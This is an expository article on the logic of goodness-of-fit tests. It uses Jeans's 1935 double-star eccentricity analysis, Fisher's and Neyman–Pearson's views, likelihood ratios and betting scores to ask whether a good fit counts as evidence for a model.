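# Can a goodness-of-fit test give evidence for a model, or can it only refute one?

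## What a goodness-of-fit test does, and what is in dispute

A goodness-of-fit test checks a model against data. A model is a hypothesis that gives a probability to each possible set of data, such as the hypothesis that a die is fair or that adult heights follow a normal curve with a certain mean and spread. The tester measures how far the observations lie from what the model predicts, then calculates how often a gap at least that large would occur if the model were true. The English statistician Karl Pearson published the best-known test of this kind, the chi-squared test, in 1900. Scientists in fields from genetics to particle physics still use it, along with many later tests that follow the same plan.

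Statisticians agree that a very bad fit counts against a model, but they disagree about what a good fit shows. Some hold that it shows only that this attempt to find fault with the model has failed, while others think it can be evidence that the model is right, at least in some circumstances. Statisticians on both sides also disagree about whether a scientist can test a model on its own, or whether data count for or against it only in comparison with a rival model that gives the same data different probabilities.

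### Discrepancy, chi-squared and P

A simple model fixes every probability, while a composite model leaves some quantities, called parameters, to be estimated from the data. The encyclopedia article *Goodness of Fit* gives "normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 15" as an example of a simple hypothesis and "normal", with nothing further specified, as a composite one.

To test either, the analyst needs a discrepancy measure, a single number that says how far the data lie from what the model predicts. When the data are counts in a set of cells, the usual choice is chi-squared:

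$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

Here O is the observed count in a cell, E is the count the model predicts on average, and the sum runs over all the cells. Squaring keeps misses in opposite directions from cancelling out. Dividing by E puts the misses on a common scale, since a miss of 5 is large where the model predicts 4 but small where it predicts 4,000. Other measures can be used, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's largest vertical gap between the predicted and observed cumulative curves. Each measure detects some departures from the model better than others. The analyst should choose one before looking at the sample, because picking a measure to match an oddity in the data exaggerates the gap.

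Even a true model almost never predicts the counts exactly, so to interpret a chi-squared of 6, the analyst has to know what values chance would produce. If we drew new data from the model many times and computed chi-squared each time, the results would closely follow a known curve, called the reference distribution, provided the expected counts were not too small. Its shape depends only on the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that are free to vary. With k cells and a fixed total there are k − 1, because the last count follows from the others. Each parameter estimated from the same data normally removes one more. The average of the distribution equals the degrees of freedom, so a true model with 4 degrees of freedom will give a chi-squared of about 4 on average.

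The p-value, or P, is the probability, if the model is true, of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed. It equals the proportion of the reference distribution at or beyond the observed value. Many users reject the model when P falls below 0.05, a threshold set by convention.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation of P assumes the model is true, so P cannot be the probability that the model is true, although it is commonly read that way. They also stress that "the model" covers every assumption behind the calculation, including how the analyst collected the data and chose which results to present. A false assumption can make P large, and a small P does not show which assumption is at fault.

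### Eighty-three double stars

In September 1935 the British astronomer James Jeans wrote to *Nature* about the age of the universe. Astronomers were then divided between a "long" time scale of about 10^13 years and a "short" one of 10^10 to 10^11 years, which the expansion of the universe seemed to require. Jeans thought double stars could settle the question. A double star, or binary, is a pair of stars orbiting each other. The eccentricity of the orbit, e, measures how elongated it is, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a long thin ellipse.

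In *大宇宙の年齢*, the Japanese version of the letter, Jeans explained that one would expect equipartition on the long time scale but not on the short one. Equipartition is a state in which energy has spread evenly through the population, much as it does among the molecules of a gas. In a population of binaries that has reached it, the number with eccentricity below e grows in proportion to e². Jeans compared this law with 116 orbits from the new edition of Robert Aitken's book on binary stars, and found good agreement among the 83 orbits with e below 0.6.

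Karl Pearson soon applied his own test to the same counts, during an argument with the statistician R. A. Fisher about what such tests are for. *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* (Inman, 1994) reprints the letters from that argument. If the law holds for orbits with e below 0.6, the share of stars in any band of e is the difference between the squares of its two limits, divided by 0.36. The band from 0.4 to 0.5 should therefore hold (0.25 − 0.16)/0.36, or a quarter, of the 83 stars, which is 20.75.

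| Eccentricity | Observed | Expected | (O − E)²/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 9.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 9 | 11.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 14 | 16.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 24 | 20.8 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 25 | 25.4 | 0.01 |
| Total | 83 | 83 | 1.69 |

Five cells with a fixed total leave 4 degrees of freedom, so the proportion of the reference distribution beyond a value x is exp(−x/2) × (1 + x/2), which is 0.79 at x = 1.69. If the law were true, about 79 samples in 100 would fit it worse than this one did.

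The result is very different for the full set of 116 stars. The law predicts about 42 orbits with e below 0.6 and 22 with e above 0.9, but Aitken's material has 83 and 7, respectively. Chi-squared is about 69 on 8 degrees of freedom, and Pearson put P at less than 0.0000005.

P therefore depends heavily on the cut at 0.6. The next tenth, from 0.6 to 0.7, contains six stars. With that tenth included, the law predicts nearly 24 there, and P drops to about 0.001. Including the tenth after that lowers P to about 0.00005. (Pearson printed somewhat different values for these two cut-offs, but they fall in the same way.) Jeans stopped at 0.6 because very eccentric binaries are hard to discover and their orbits are hard to measure reliably, so a catalogue will contain too few of them.

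This is a sensible reason, but Jeans had given a different one seven years earlier. In *Astronomy and cosmogony* (1928), he compared the same law with 68 visual binaries (pairs that a telescope can separate) and found the same pattern, with good agreement up to an eccentricity of 0.6 and failure beyond. He then saw no reason why binaries of high or low eccentricity should be especially easy to discover. He attributed the shortage to the stars' age rather than to a defect of the catalogue, because encounters with other stars had not yet had time to finish the adjustment. In his chapter on *The Ages of the Stars*, he took the partial agreement to indicate an age of about 5 × 10^12 years.

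A P of 0.79 does not reflect this history, because the calculation assumes the cut was fixed before anyone saw the counts. Placing the cut where the counts stop agreeing with the model tends to make P larger.

### From the law to the age of the stars

Jeans called the agreement "far too good to be accidental" and "strong evidence" for the long time scale. Pearson's test bears only on the first of the two steps to that conclusion, from the counts to the e² law. The second step goes from the law to equipartition and great age.

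The second step was shown to fail within two years. In 1937 the astronomer Victor Ambartsumian showed that binaries can obey the e² law without having reached equipartition. He needed to assume only that the density of binaries, across all possible positions and motions, depends on the energy of the orbit alone. *The Ambartsumian distribution* (Antognini 2014) describes Jeans's error as affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A then B" and "B" to "A".

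Makarov (2025), in *Distributions of wide binary stars in theory and in Gaia data*, retraces the derivation. Take binaries of one energy, and let L be the angular momentum of a circular orbit with that energy. An orbit of eccentricity e then has angular momentum Γ = L√(1 − e²), so orbits with eccentricity below e are those with Γ above that value. The number of ways to orient an orbit in space makes the density at each Γ proportional to Γ itself. Adding up gives

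$$\int_{L\sqrt{1-e^2}}^{L} \Gamma \, d\Gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}L^2 e^2$$

which grows as e². The same holds at every energy, so it does not matter how the energies are distributed, and equipartition never enters.

Astronomers later abandoned the long time scale. In *The Time Scale of Our Universe*, Öpik (1954) judged the evidence against it overwhelming. He complained that Jeans had selected data that seemed to agree with his assumption and overlooked wide pairs and star clusters, which should have broken up long ago if the stars were that old. Astronomers now put the age of the universe at just under 14 billion years, closer to the short time scale than the long one.

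The evidence for the law is more mixed. Tokovinin (2020), in *Eccentricity distribution of wide low-mass binaries*, found that very wide pairs observed by the Gaia space telescope follow it closely. Zakamska (2021), in *The eccentricity distribution of wide binaries and their individual measurements*, also used Gaia data and found that the distribution changes with the distance between the two stars. It is nearly uniform at about 100 times the Earth-Sun distance, and at more than 1,000 times, it is tilted even further towards high eccentricities than Jeans's law. Geller, Leigh and colleagues (2019), in *In Search of the Thermal Eccentricity Distribution*, simulated binaries in star clusters and found that, for nearly all of them, encounters fail to turn a uniform distribution into the e² law within the cluster's lifetime. Where the law does hold, then, the binaries probably formed with that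 distribution rather than acquiring it in the way Jeans had in mind.

### Likelihood and Bayes' theorem

P adds up the probabilities of all results with a larger discrepancy than the one observed, even though none of them occurred. The likelihood of a model is the probability of only the observed data under that model. For the 83 stars, the probability of getting exactly 11, 9, 14, 24 and 25 under Jeans's law is about 0.0001.

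This low probability is not damning, because there are so many ways to spread 83 stars over five bands that even the most probable has a probability of only about 0.0002. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Projections for Beyond the Standard Model Physics* (2026) makes the same point about an example from particle physics, and turns to a p-value for that reason. The other way to interpret a likelihood is to divide it by the likelihood of an alternative model, which gives a likelihood ratio.

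Likelihood ratios are also what connects data to the probability of a model. Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, reads:

$$\frac{\Pr(M_1 \mid x)}{\Pr(M_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\Pr(M_1)}{\Pr(M_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(x \mid M_1)}{\Pr(x \mid M_2)}$$

The odds on one model against another after seeing the data x equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone puts the odds on M₁ against M₂ at 1 to 4, and the data are ten times as probable under M₁ as under M₂. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the new odds are 10 to 4. If these are the only two models being considered, the probability of M₁ has risen from 0.2 to about 0.71. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. This is one way to explain the error in Jeans's second step. If binaries would follow the e² law on either time scale, the counts cannot shift the odds between the time scales, however well the law fits.

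According to the *Practical Guide*, an ordinary goodness-of-fit test involves only the hypothesis and the observation. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), another work on particle physics, instead treats the test as comparing the model with an alternative that reproduces the data exactly. The discrepancy measure is then −2 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's likelihood to that of the perfectly fitting alternative. For the double stars, this alternative gives each band its observed share, and its likelihood is about 0.00025. The measure comes to 1.71 and the chi-squared is 1.69, so the two readings give nearly the same number here. But nobody proposed the perfectly fitting model before seeing the data, and no other model can fit better, so the comparison is informative only about how much worse the tested model fits.

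### What "evidence for a model" can mean

People who argue over whether a good fit is evidence for a model often mean different things by evidence.

In the Bayesian sense, data are evidence for a model if they make the model more probable than it was before. This requires someone to give the model a probability before seeing the data.

Data may also favour one model over another without anyone saying how probable either is. The usual statement of this idea is the law of likelihood, which says that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first than under the second. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) sets out this law before criticising it. Data that favour a model over a rival do not necessarily make that model more probable. For example, three models might each start with a probability of one third and give the data probabilities of 0.2, 0.1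 and 0.9. The data favour the first model over the second by two to one, yet the first model's probability falls from one third to one sixth, because the third model gives the data a much higher probability.

In another sense, a model gains evidence by passing a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a test severe. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) quotes her principle that data are good evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a severe test, and are not good evidence if the procedure had very little chance of exposing the hypothesis as false. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) explains that, in Mayo's account, agreement with the data alone need not support a hypothesis.

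Data can also be evidence for a model in the comparative sense but not in this one. A "model" on which the counts were certain to be 11, 9, 14, 24 and 25 has a likelihood of 1, so the data favour it over Jeans's law by more than 9,000 to 1. But anyone can write down such a model after seeing the counts, and it is then certain to fit them.

None of the three senses amounts to proof, because many models can fit the same data, and a model that fits today may fail on a larger sample. Someone who reports a good P also need not accept any of the three senses. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) describes a more modest reading, which it traces to Pearson's 1900 paper, that P measures how compatible the data are with the model and implies no support for the model. *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* takes the same view.

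Accepting a model is different again, because it means deciding to use the model for some purpose. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, argues that this decision requires weighing compatibility together with the quality of the data, the plausibility of the assumptions and the consequences of being wrong. The e² law is an example of a model accepted for use. According to Geller and colleagues, most published models of star clusters start their binaries with it, even though most observed samples are flatter. This may lead to overpredicting mergers among moderately separated binaries by a factor of about two.

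## How a bad fit counts against a model, and whether that needs an alternative

Karl Pearson tested Jeans's law on all 116 orbits and got a P below 0.0000005. Few people would still believe after that result that the law describes the whole catalogue. But concluding from a small P that the law is false requires a further argument. Fisher gave the best-known one, which statisticians and philosophers still dispute.

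### Fisher's disjunction

Fisher reasoned that if the data are very improbable under a model, then either "an exceptionally rare chance has occurred" or the model is not true. Saint-Mont (2018), in *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests*, compares this with the case where an outcome has zero probability under the model. If that outcome occurs, the model is false by modus tollens, the rule that "if A then B" and "not B" together imply "not A". For example, a single orbit with an eccentricity of 0.7 would refute a model on which every eccentricity is below 0.6, but no orbit could refute Jeans's law this way, because the law allows every eccentricity from 0 up to 1.

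The disjunction holds whenever P is small, but it does not settle which of the two possibilities is true. To conclude that the model is false, Fisher also needs the premise that very improbable events do not normally happen. *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* (2024) attributes the whole force of a significance test to this premise, which it classes as metaphysical, rather than to modus tollens. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) uses a more careful version, Cournot's principle, which covers only events specified before the trial. If a specified event of negligible probability then happens, the tester rejects the model.

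The psychologist Jacob Cohen tried to discredit Fisher's argument by comparing it to this one: most Americans are not members of Congress, this person is a member of Congress, so this person is probably not an American. *To P or not to P* (2013) defends Fisher by citing Hagen, who pointed out that Fisher's hypothesis is about the population a sample comes from, while Cohen's conclusion is about the person sampled. A proper parallel would conclude that either a rare event has occurred, or the population is not the American one, or the selection was not random.

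Hagen's correction rescues the disjunction, but it does not help us choose between its parts. Members of Congress are even rarer in other countries than in the United States, so a foreign population would explain the observation worse than the American one does. Anyone who meets a member of Congress should prefer the rare chance or the biased selection, but can see this only by comparing the explanations.

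### One exact sequence of 100 tosses

Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has probability 2^−100, or about 8 in 10^31. One of these sequences must occur, so if a probability this small were enough to reject a model, we would reject the fair-coin model after any 100 tosses. *A fuzzy take on the logical issues of statistical hypothesis testing* (2021) concludes that no probabilistic version of modus tollens can exist, and cites the philosopher Elliott Sober for the same view.

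A result can even favour a model that gives it a very low probability. Suppose the sequence contains exactly 50 heads, and the only other possibility is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The biased coin gives the sequence a probability of 0.6^50 × 0.4^50, which is about 7.7 times smaller than the fair coin's 2^−100. If the two coins were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the coin is fair rises from 0.5 to about 0.89.

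There is also no natural line below which a probability counts as small. Saint-Mont notes that 1/100 is small if there are ten possible outcomes and large if there are a million. For a continuous measurement, such as a length, every exact value has a probability of zero, yet one of them turns up. Genin (2022), in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, recalls that Popper wanted scientists to decide to treat sufficiently improbable events as ruled out. Scientists would still have to agree on which events are improbable enough.

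Some statisticians concluded that rejecting a hypothesis always involves comparing it with an alternative. Egon Pearson, Karl's son, wrote in 1938 that the only valid reason for rejecting a statistical hypothesis is that an alternative explains the observations "with a greater degree of probability". W. S. Gosset, who published as "Student", had suggested much the same to him in a 1926 letter. The statistician Richard Royall later went further, measuring evidence by the likelihood ratio alone and disregarding the probabilities of unobserved results.

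### Counting the more extreme results

Fisher's defenders reply that people test a coin with a statistic, such as the number of heads, rather than with the probability of the exact sequence. The tester calculates P, also called a tail area, from that statistic. P is small only for some samples, unlike the probability of an exact sequence, which is small for any long series of tosses.

Saint-Mont gives the oldest recorded example. In 1710 John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 successive years. If each sex were equally likely to come out ahead in any year, this record would have probability 2^−82. The record is striking because it lies at the far end of a scale, the number of years in which boys led, and because a cause that favours boys would tend to put it there. Its low probability does not make it striking, because every other pattern of boy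 years and girl years is equally improbable. If boys had led in only 80 of the years, the tail area would be the probability of 80, 81 or 82 such years, about 7 × 10^−22.

When a test uses tail areas, results nobody observed affect the verdict. Saint-Mont imagines two models that each give the observed value a probability of 0.02. The first gives all the smaller values together a probability of 0.01, and the second gives them 0.4. If small values count against a model, the tail areas are 0.03 and 0.42, so a test at the 0.05 level rejects the first model and keeps the second, although both predicted the observed value equally well. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys complained in 1939 that such a test could reject a true hypothesis for failing to predict "observable results that have not occurred". Fisher himself called the practice "not very defensible save as an approximation".

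*Statistical Significance Tests* (Cox, 1982) offers a better defence. If we treated the observed result as just decisive against the model, we would have to treat anything more extreme as decisive too, and P is the probability that we would then reject the model if it were true. In Cox's example, 60 out of 100 patients do better on a drug than on a placebo and 40 do worse. If the drug makes no difference, the number who do better on it behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of 60 or more is about 0.029. If the tester would also have counted 40 or fewer against the model, P doubles to 0.057. The model alone does not determine which figure is right.

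Cox also requires that large values of the statistic "point to relevant departures from the null hypothesis", which here is the model under test. His defence therefore relies on some idea of how the model might fail, but not on a second model that assigns every result a probability. This seems to be the most defensible form of Fisher's position. Spielman (1974), in *The Logic of Tests of Significance*, judged Fisher's reasoning far more cogent than its critics had realised, but still found that it does not logically support the inferences people draw with it.

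### Neyman's objection

The choice of statistic worried mathematicians long before Fisher. *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* (Mayo, 2019) traces the dispute to Joseph Bertrand, who considered in 1889 whether the stars of the Pleiades are too close together to have been grouped by chance. He could measure closeness by the smallest circle that contains them, by the largest angle between them, or in other ways, and he saw no reason to prefer one. He called such calculations "a delusion and an abuse". Émile Borel replied that they were sound if the tester chose a remarkable feature before looking at the data.

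The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who worked with Egon Pearson, later turned Bertrand's worry into a proof, which can be illustrated with coin tosses. Any sequence of 100 heads and tails can serve as a reference, and the statistic is the number of actual tosses that match it. If the coin is fair, each toss matches with probability 1/2, so the number of matches has the same distribution for every reference. Counting heads is the case where the reference is all heads. If the reference is the sequence that came up, there are 100 matches and the tail area is 2^−100. Every possible sample therefore refutes the fair coin on some statistic of this kind, and the fair-coin model gives no reason to prefer one reference to another.

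Neyman's own example was Student's test of whether normally distributed measurements have a mean of zero. Student's statistic z is the sample mean divided by the sample standard deviation. Neyman built another statistic, ζ, around the difference between the first two measurements. When the true mean is zero, ζ has the same distribution as z, but |zζ| is always at most 1, so whenever one is large the other is small.

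We can picture a sample of n measurements as an arrow in n-dimensional space. If the true mean is zero, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. Student's z is large when the arrow points nearly along the line on which all the measurements are equal. The statistic ζ is large when the arrow points nearly along a certain line at right angles to that one, so z and ζ can't both be large for the same sample. A tester who may choose the line after seeing the data can always choose the arrow's own direction, which makes the statistic infinite.

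Borel's advice to choose beforehand stops testers from searching for a rejection, but it doesn't settle what they should choose. The philosopher Michael Redhead raised this objection in 1974. As Genin puts it, competing rules for rejection may give conflicting verdicts on every sample. For example, the first five tosses of a coin can form 32 patterns. Each pattern can define a test that rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair if the tosses match that pattern. A tester can choose any of these tests in advance, and each will reject a fair coin only about 3% of the time. But for any sequence of five tosses, one test rejects and the other 31 do not.

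Max Albert replied to Redhead that real observations are never continuous, and that the paradox depends on treating them as if they were. This reply removes some of the freedom to redescribe the data, but it does not help with exact sequences of fair coin tosses, which are already discrete and all equally probable.

### Choosing the rejection region

In 1971 the philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a falsifying rule that uses only the model under test. Roughly, the tester may reject the model if the observed value falls in a region whose total probability is low and in which every value is much less probable than the most probable value. For the number of heads in 100 tosses, the most probable value is 50, with a probability of about 0.08. Getting 65 heads is about 90 times less probable, so a region of 65 or more heads and 35 or fewer would qualify. The 32 tests on the first five tosses would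 not, since all the sequences are equally probable.

The rule still depends on how the tester describes the data. If the data are the exact sequence, the rule never rejects a fair coin. If they are the number of matches with a reference sequence, the tester can choose any reference. For continuous measurements, even the most probable value depends on the scale. The waiting time t until a particle decays often follows an exponential distribution, which is highest at t = 0. If a physicist records x = √t instead, the distribution is zero at x = 0 and highest somewhere further out, so a very short wait is among the most probable values of t but among the least probable values of x. Saint-Mont quotes the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who saw this as the reason Fisher had to use tail areas. If the tester names no alternative, tail areas are the only measure that stays the same when the scale changes.

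Neyman and Egon Pearson made the alternative an explicit part of the test. They distinguished the error of rejecting a true model from the error of keeping a false one. They then fixed the probability of the first error, at 0.05 for example, and looked for the rejection region, the set of samples that lead to rejection, that minimizes the probability of the second. When the model and the alternative each specify a single probability distribution, this region consists of the samples with the highest likelihood ratio of alternative to model, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

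To prove this, let R contain all the samples whose likelihood ratio exceeds some number k, and let W be any other region that is no more probable than R under the model. Once the samples that R and W share are removed, what is left of W is no more probable under the model than what is left of R. Each sample left in R is more than k times as probable under the alternative as under the model, while each sample left in W is at most k times as probable. R is therefore at least as probable as W under the alternative, so W is no better than R at detecting the alternative.

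If the model is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio for h heads in 100 tosses is 1.2^h × 0.8^(100 − h). This rises with h, so the best test rejects the model when there are many heads. At the 0.05 level, it rejects at 59 or more, which happens about 4% of the time with the fair coin and about 62% of the time with the biased one. A test that rejects when the tosses begin heads, tails, heads, heads, tails also rejects the fair coin only about 3% of the time, but it detects the biased coin less than 4% of the time.

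The best region changes with the alternative. If the biased coin instead lands heads 40% of the time, the best test rejects at 41 heads or fewer, and the previous test would detect this coin only about once in 10,000 runs. Genin notes that typically no region is best against every alternative, so the tester has to favour some alternatives over others.

Gillies objected that Neyman and Pearson restrict the alternatives artificially. Their coin example assumes that the tosses are independent and that the coin's bias never changes, so the only question left is which of two values the bias has. Scientists often have no such list of alternatives. Neyman himself described such a case. Geoffrey Beall had counted insect larvae on plots of a field, and his counts were far from the Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when each larva lands on a plot independently of the others. Neyman and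 Beall looked for the reason only after they saw the bad fit. The reason was that moths lay their eggs in batches, so a plot with one larva usually has several.

A model that allowed for the batches fitted Beall's counts. It also fitted counts of wild currant and gooseberry bushes on 64 strips of land. The Poisson distribution predicted that about 19 strips would have no bushes, but 42 had none. Chi-squared was 41.7 for the Poisson distribution and 1.9 for the batch model.

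Here the bad fit came before the alternative, which supports Gillies. But counting the larvae on each plot is also a good way to notice clumping. Comparing the total numbers in two halves of the field might have shown nothing unusual.

Naming an alternative does not guarantee that a rejection rests on evidence. In *Statistical tests* (2016), a chapter first published in 1965, the philosopher Ian Hacking distinguishes rejecting a hypothesis because of the evidence against it from rejecting it as part of a good general strategy, and warns that the best strategy may sometimes reject a hypothesis when there is little evidence against it. For example, if we toss the coin 1,000 times, the best test at the 0.05 level, with the 60% coin as the alternative, rejects the fair coin at 527 heads. But 527 is much closer to 500 than to 600, and the result is nearly 13,000 times more probable with the fair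 coin than with the 60% coin. The rejection follows the rules of the test but fails Egon Pearson's condition of 1938.

Neyman and Pearson wrote in 1933 that no test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence about a particular hypothesis, and that they wanted rules that would seldom mislead in the long run. Mayo disagrees with the many readers who have taken this to mean that their tests have nothing to do with evidence. She argues that the passage, in context, is about Bertrand's problem, in which someone notices a striking group of stars and only afterwards asks how improbable it was. On her reading, a test can support an inference if the tester fixes the statistic in advance and considers the ways the model could be wrong.

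### Alternatives hidden in a statistic

Fisher did not believe that a test needs an alternative, but one of his own tests suggests he had one in mind. A colleague said she could tell by taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher proposed to give her eight cups, four of each kind. If she is guessing, all 70 ways of sorting them are equally probable. He would reject the hypothesis that she is guessing only if she got every cup right, which has a probability of 1/70, or about 0.014. But under that hypothesis the other 69 answers are just as probable, and a test at the 0.05 level could reject on any three of the 70. *R. A. Fisher's Exact Test Revisited* (2024) says the natural explanation is that Fisher was thinking of a taster with some ability.

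In other cases, the tester does not know what the alternative is. Particle physicists have sometimes fitted a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the data most probable, and then used the size of that highest likelihood as a measure of fit. A low value seemed to mean a bad fit. Heinrich, in *Pitfalls of Goodness-of-Fit from Likelihood*, written for a physics conference in 2003, tried this on N decay times from an exponential distribution with an unknown mean. If τ̂ is the average of the observed times, the maximised likelihood satisfies

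$$-\ln L_{\max} = N(1 + \ln \hat{\tau})$$

The formula uses only the number of decay times and their average. Four decays at exactly 2 microseconds each would score the same as decays at 0.1, 0.9, 2 and 5 microseconds, although the first set looks nothing like an exponential sample. To get P, the physicist simulates new samples using the observed average as the true mean. The simulated scores then centre on the observed one, so P is about 50% for any data. Heinrich suspects that the method lasted partly because these values look reasonable.

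He explains the failure by rewriting the score as a likelihood ratio. A flat distribution over the range of the data gives every sample the same likelihood. Dividing the model's likelihood by this constant does not change the ranking of samples, so the supposed measure of fit compares the model with a flat distribution. That distribution is flat only on the scale the physicist used, so the score changes if times are replaced by their square roots.

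A model can pass a comparison with a flat distribution more easily when it is wrong than when it is right. Heinrich takes an exponential distribution with its mean fixed at 1, for which the score is the sum of the times. If the model is true, the sum of 100 observations averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If the times instead come from a triangular distribution that rises from 0 to a peak at 1 and falls back to 0 at 2, the sum still averages 100, but its standard deviation is only about 4. A test that rejects 5% of true exponential samples would therefore almost never reject triangular ones.

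Heinrich distinguishes sharply between comparing two hypotheses and testing goodness of fit, so his case does not prove that every test of fit has a hidden alternative. But even broad tests detect some departures from a model much better than others. In 1936, Egon Pearson and Chandra Sekar compared a statistician who does not know which alternatives to expect to a carpenter who is called to an unknown job and may bring only one tool. They wrote that an all-purpose tool is likely to be far less sensitive at any particular job than a specialised one.

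For example, we can divide 100 tosses into five blocks of 20 and calculate chi-squared from the number of heads in each block. At the 0.05 level, this detects the 60% coin less than a third of the time, while a two-sided test on the total number of heads detects it about half the time. The block test does better if the coin favours heads in some blocks and tails in others, since the total may then look normal. More generally, Arnold Janssen proved in *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests* (2000) that any such test has much power only against departures in a limited number of directions, however broad it looks. Against other departures of the same size, it rejects hardly more often than it would reject a true model.

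The chi-squared test on the double stars can't detect how eccentricities are spread within a band. All 25 stars between 0.5 and 0.6 could have had an eccentricity of 0.599, and chi-squared would still be 1.69. The test can detect only a different set of shares for the bands, and the perfectly fitting model described earlier is the extreme case.

This helps to explain why the full catalogue counts so heavily against Jeans's law when an exact sequence of tosses does not count against a fair coin. If we group the 116 orbits into three bands, divided at eccentricities of 0.6 and 0.9, the law predicts about 42, 52 and 22 orbits, while the catalogue has 83, 26 and 7. A model with the observed shares makes these counts about 25 trillion times more probable than the law does. Some model chosen after seeing the data will always do better than a true one, but with only three bands, the probability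 that it does so by a factor of more than 20 is only about 0.05. With an exact sequence of 100 tosses, a model chosen afterwards can always make the result 2^100 times more probable than the fair coin does, so that factor is not evidence against the coin.

The poor fit does not help decide between Jeans's two explanations for the shortage of elongated orbits.

### Tests as bets

The statistician Glenn Shafer found a way to derive an alternative from a test. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) treats testing a model P as betting against it. The sceptic pays 1 unit before seeing the data y and then receives a payoff S(y). The payoff cannot be negative and must average 1 under P, so the bet is fair if the model is true. The payoff is called the betting score, or in other work the e-value, and a large one discredits the model. These conditions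 ensure that a true model has at most a 1/20 chance of producing a score of 20 or more.

Now multiply the payoff for each possible result by the probability that the model gives it, and call the product Q(y). These products are never negative, and they add up to 1:

$$\sum_y Q(y) = \sum_y S(y)\,P(y) = 1$$

So Q is a probability distribution, which Shafer calls the implied alternative. Since S = Q/P, the betting score is the likelihood ratio of the implied alternative to the model. Choosing a bet therefore means choosing an alternative to the model, even if the bettor didn't have one in mind.

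Suppose the sceptic suspects that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The matching bet pays 1.2^h × 0.8^(100 − h) for h heads in 100 tosses.

| Heads | Payoff for 1 unit |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.13 |
| 55 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 7.5 |
| 65 | 57 |

Shafer also defines an implied target, roughly the score the sceptic can hope for if the implied alternative is right. It is the exponential of the average of ln S under Q, about 7.5 for this bet.

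An ordinary test is an all-or-nothing bet. The test that rejects at 59 or more heads in 100 tosses has a probability of 0.044 of rejecting a fair coin, so the equivalent bet pays 1/0.044, or about 23 units, at 59 or more heads and nothing otherwise. The alternative implied by this bet gives every result below 59 heads a probability of zero and spreads its probability over the other results in the same proportions as a fair coin. This is an odd alternative, because a coin that can land heads 59 times can also land heads 58 times. Neyman and Pearson chose the rejection region with a sensible alternative in mind, but a report of only "rejected at 0.05" omits that alternative.

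The two forms of test also treat further data differently. Saint-Mont quotes the statistician Jerome Cornfield on an experimenter who narrowly misses significance at the 0.05 level and asks how many more observations are needed. No number is enough, because the first test already had a 0.05 chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, and a second chance to reject it would raise the total above 0.05. A sceptic who bets on each toss in turn can keep adding tosses, because if the coin is fair, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

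A published P can also be turned into a betting score, but this requires choosing a formula. If the model is true, P is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, at least for continuous data. The average of −ln P is then 1, so −ln P is a valid payoff. It gives 0.24 for the 83 double stars, where P was 0.79, and more than 14 for all 116. Shafer called the choice of formula "fundamentally arbitrary". *There are natural scores* (2021) disputes this, arguing that the aims of a study, such as measuring information or making a decision, can justify some formulas over others.

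Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, uses a rule of thumb from Jeffreys that converts a P-value of 0.05 to a score of about 3.2 and a P-value of 0.01 to a score of 10. The formula −ln P gives 3.0 and 4.6. The rule and the formula nearly agree at 0.05 but differ by a factor of about two at 0.01, because they imply different alternatives. Vovk adds that betting scores essentially coincide with Bayes factors when the model is simple, but not when it is composite.

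What a losing bet shows depends on the alternative it implies. Shafer argues that if the implied alternative was plausible and the target was high, a low score indicates that the alternative is no better than the model. If the coin lands heads 50 times, the sceptic gets back 0.13 units, and the result favours the fair coin over the 60% coin by 7.7 to 1. The all-or-nothing bet pays nothing on the same result, but this rules out only an alternative that nobody had proposed, a coin that always lands heads at least 59 times.

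A lost bet on one alternative also doesn't count against the others. If the tosses were fifty heads followed by fifty tails, the bet on the 60% coin would still pay 0.13, but a bet on a coin that repeats its previous result 90% of the time would pay about 2 × 10^24.

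## What a good fit shows: Karl Pearson, Fisher and Berkson

In August 1935 Hugo Buchanan-Wollaston, a naturalist at the British government's fisheries laboratory in Lowestoft, wrote to *Nature* to complain about how scientists interpret statistical tests. He had recently studied under Fisher, working on how to tell races of herring apart by counting their vertebrae. Fisher replied to his letter once and Karl Pearson replied twice.

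### The letters to *Nature*

Buchanan-Wollaston imagined a scientist who tests whether a sample comes from a normal population and finds P just above 0.05. He complained that many people conclude from such a result that the population is probably normal, when the test has only failed to show that it isn't. Infinitely many other curves would pass the same test, and the scientist has no reason to pick the normal one unless something besides the test favours it. Buchanan-Wollaston thought the chi-squared test, as people usually applied it, was "quite useless" for finding out whether a simple law holds.

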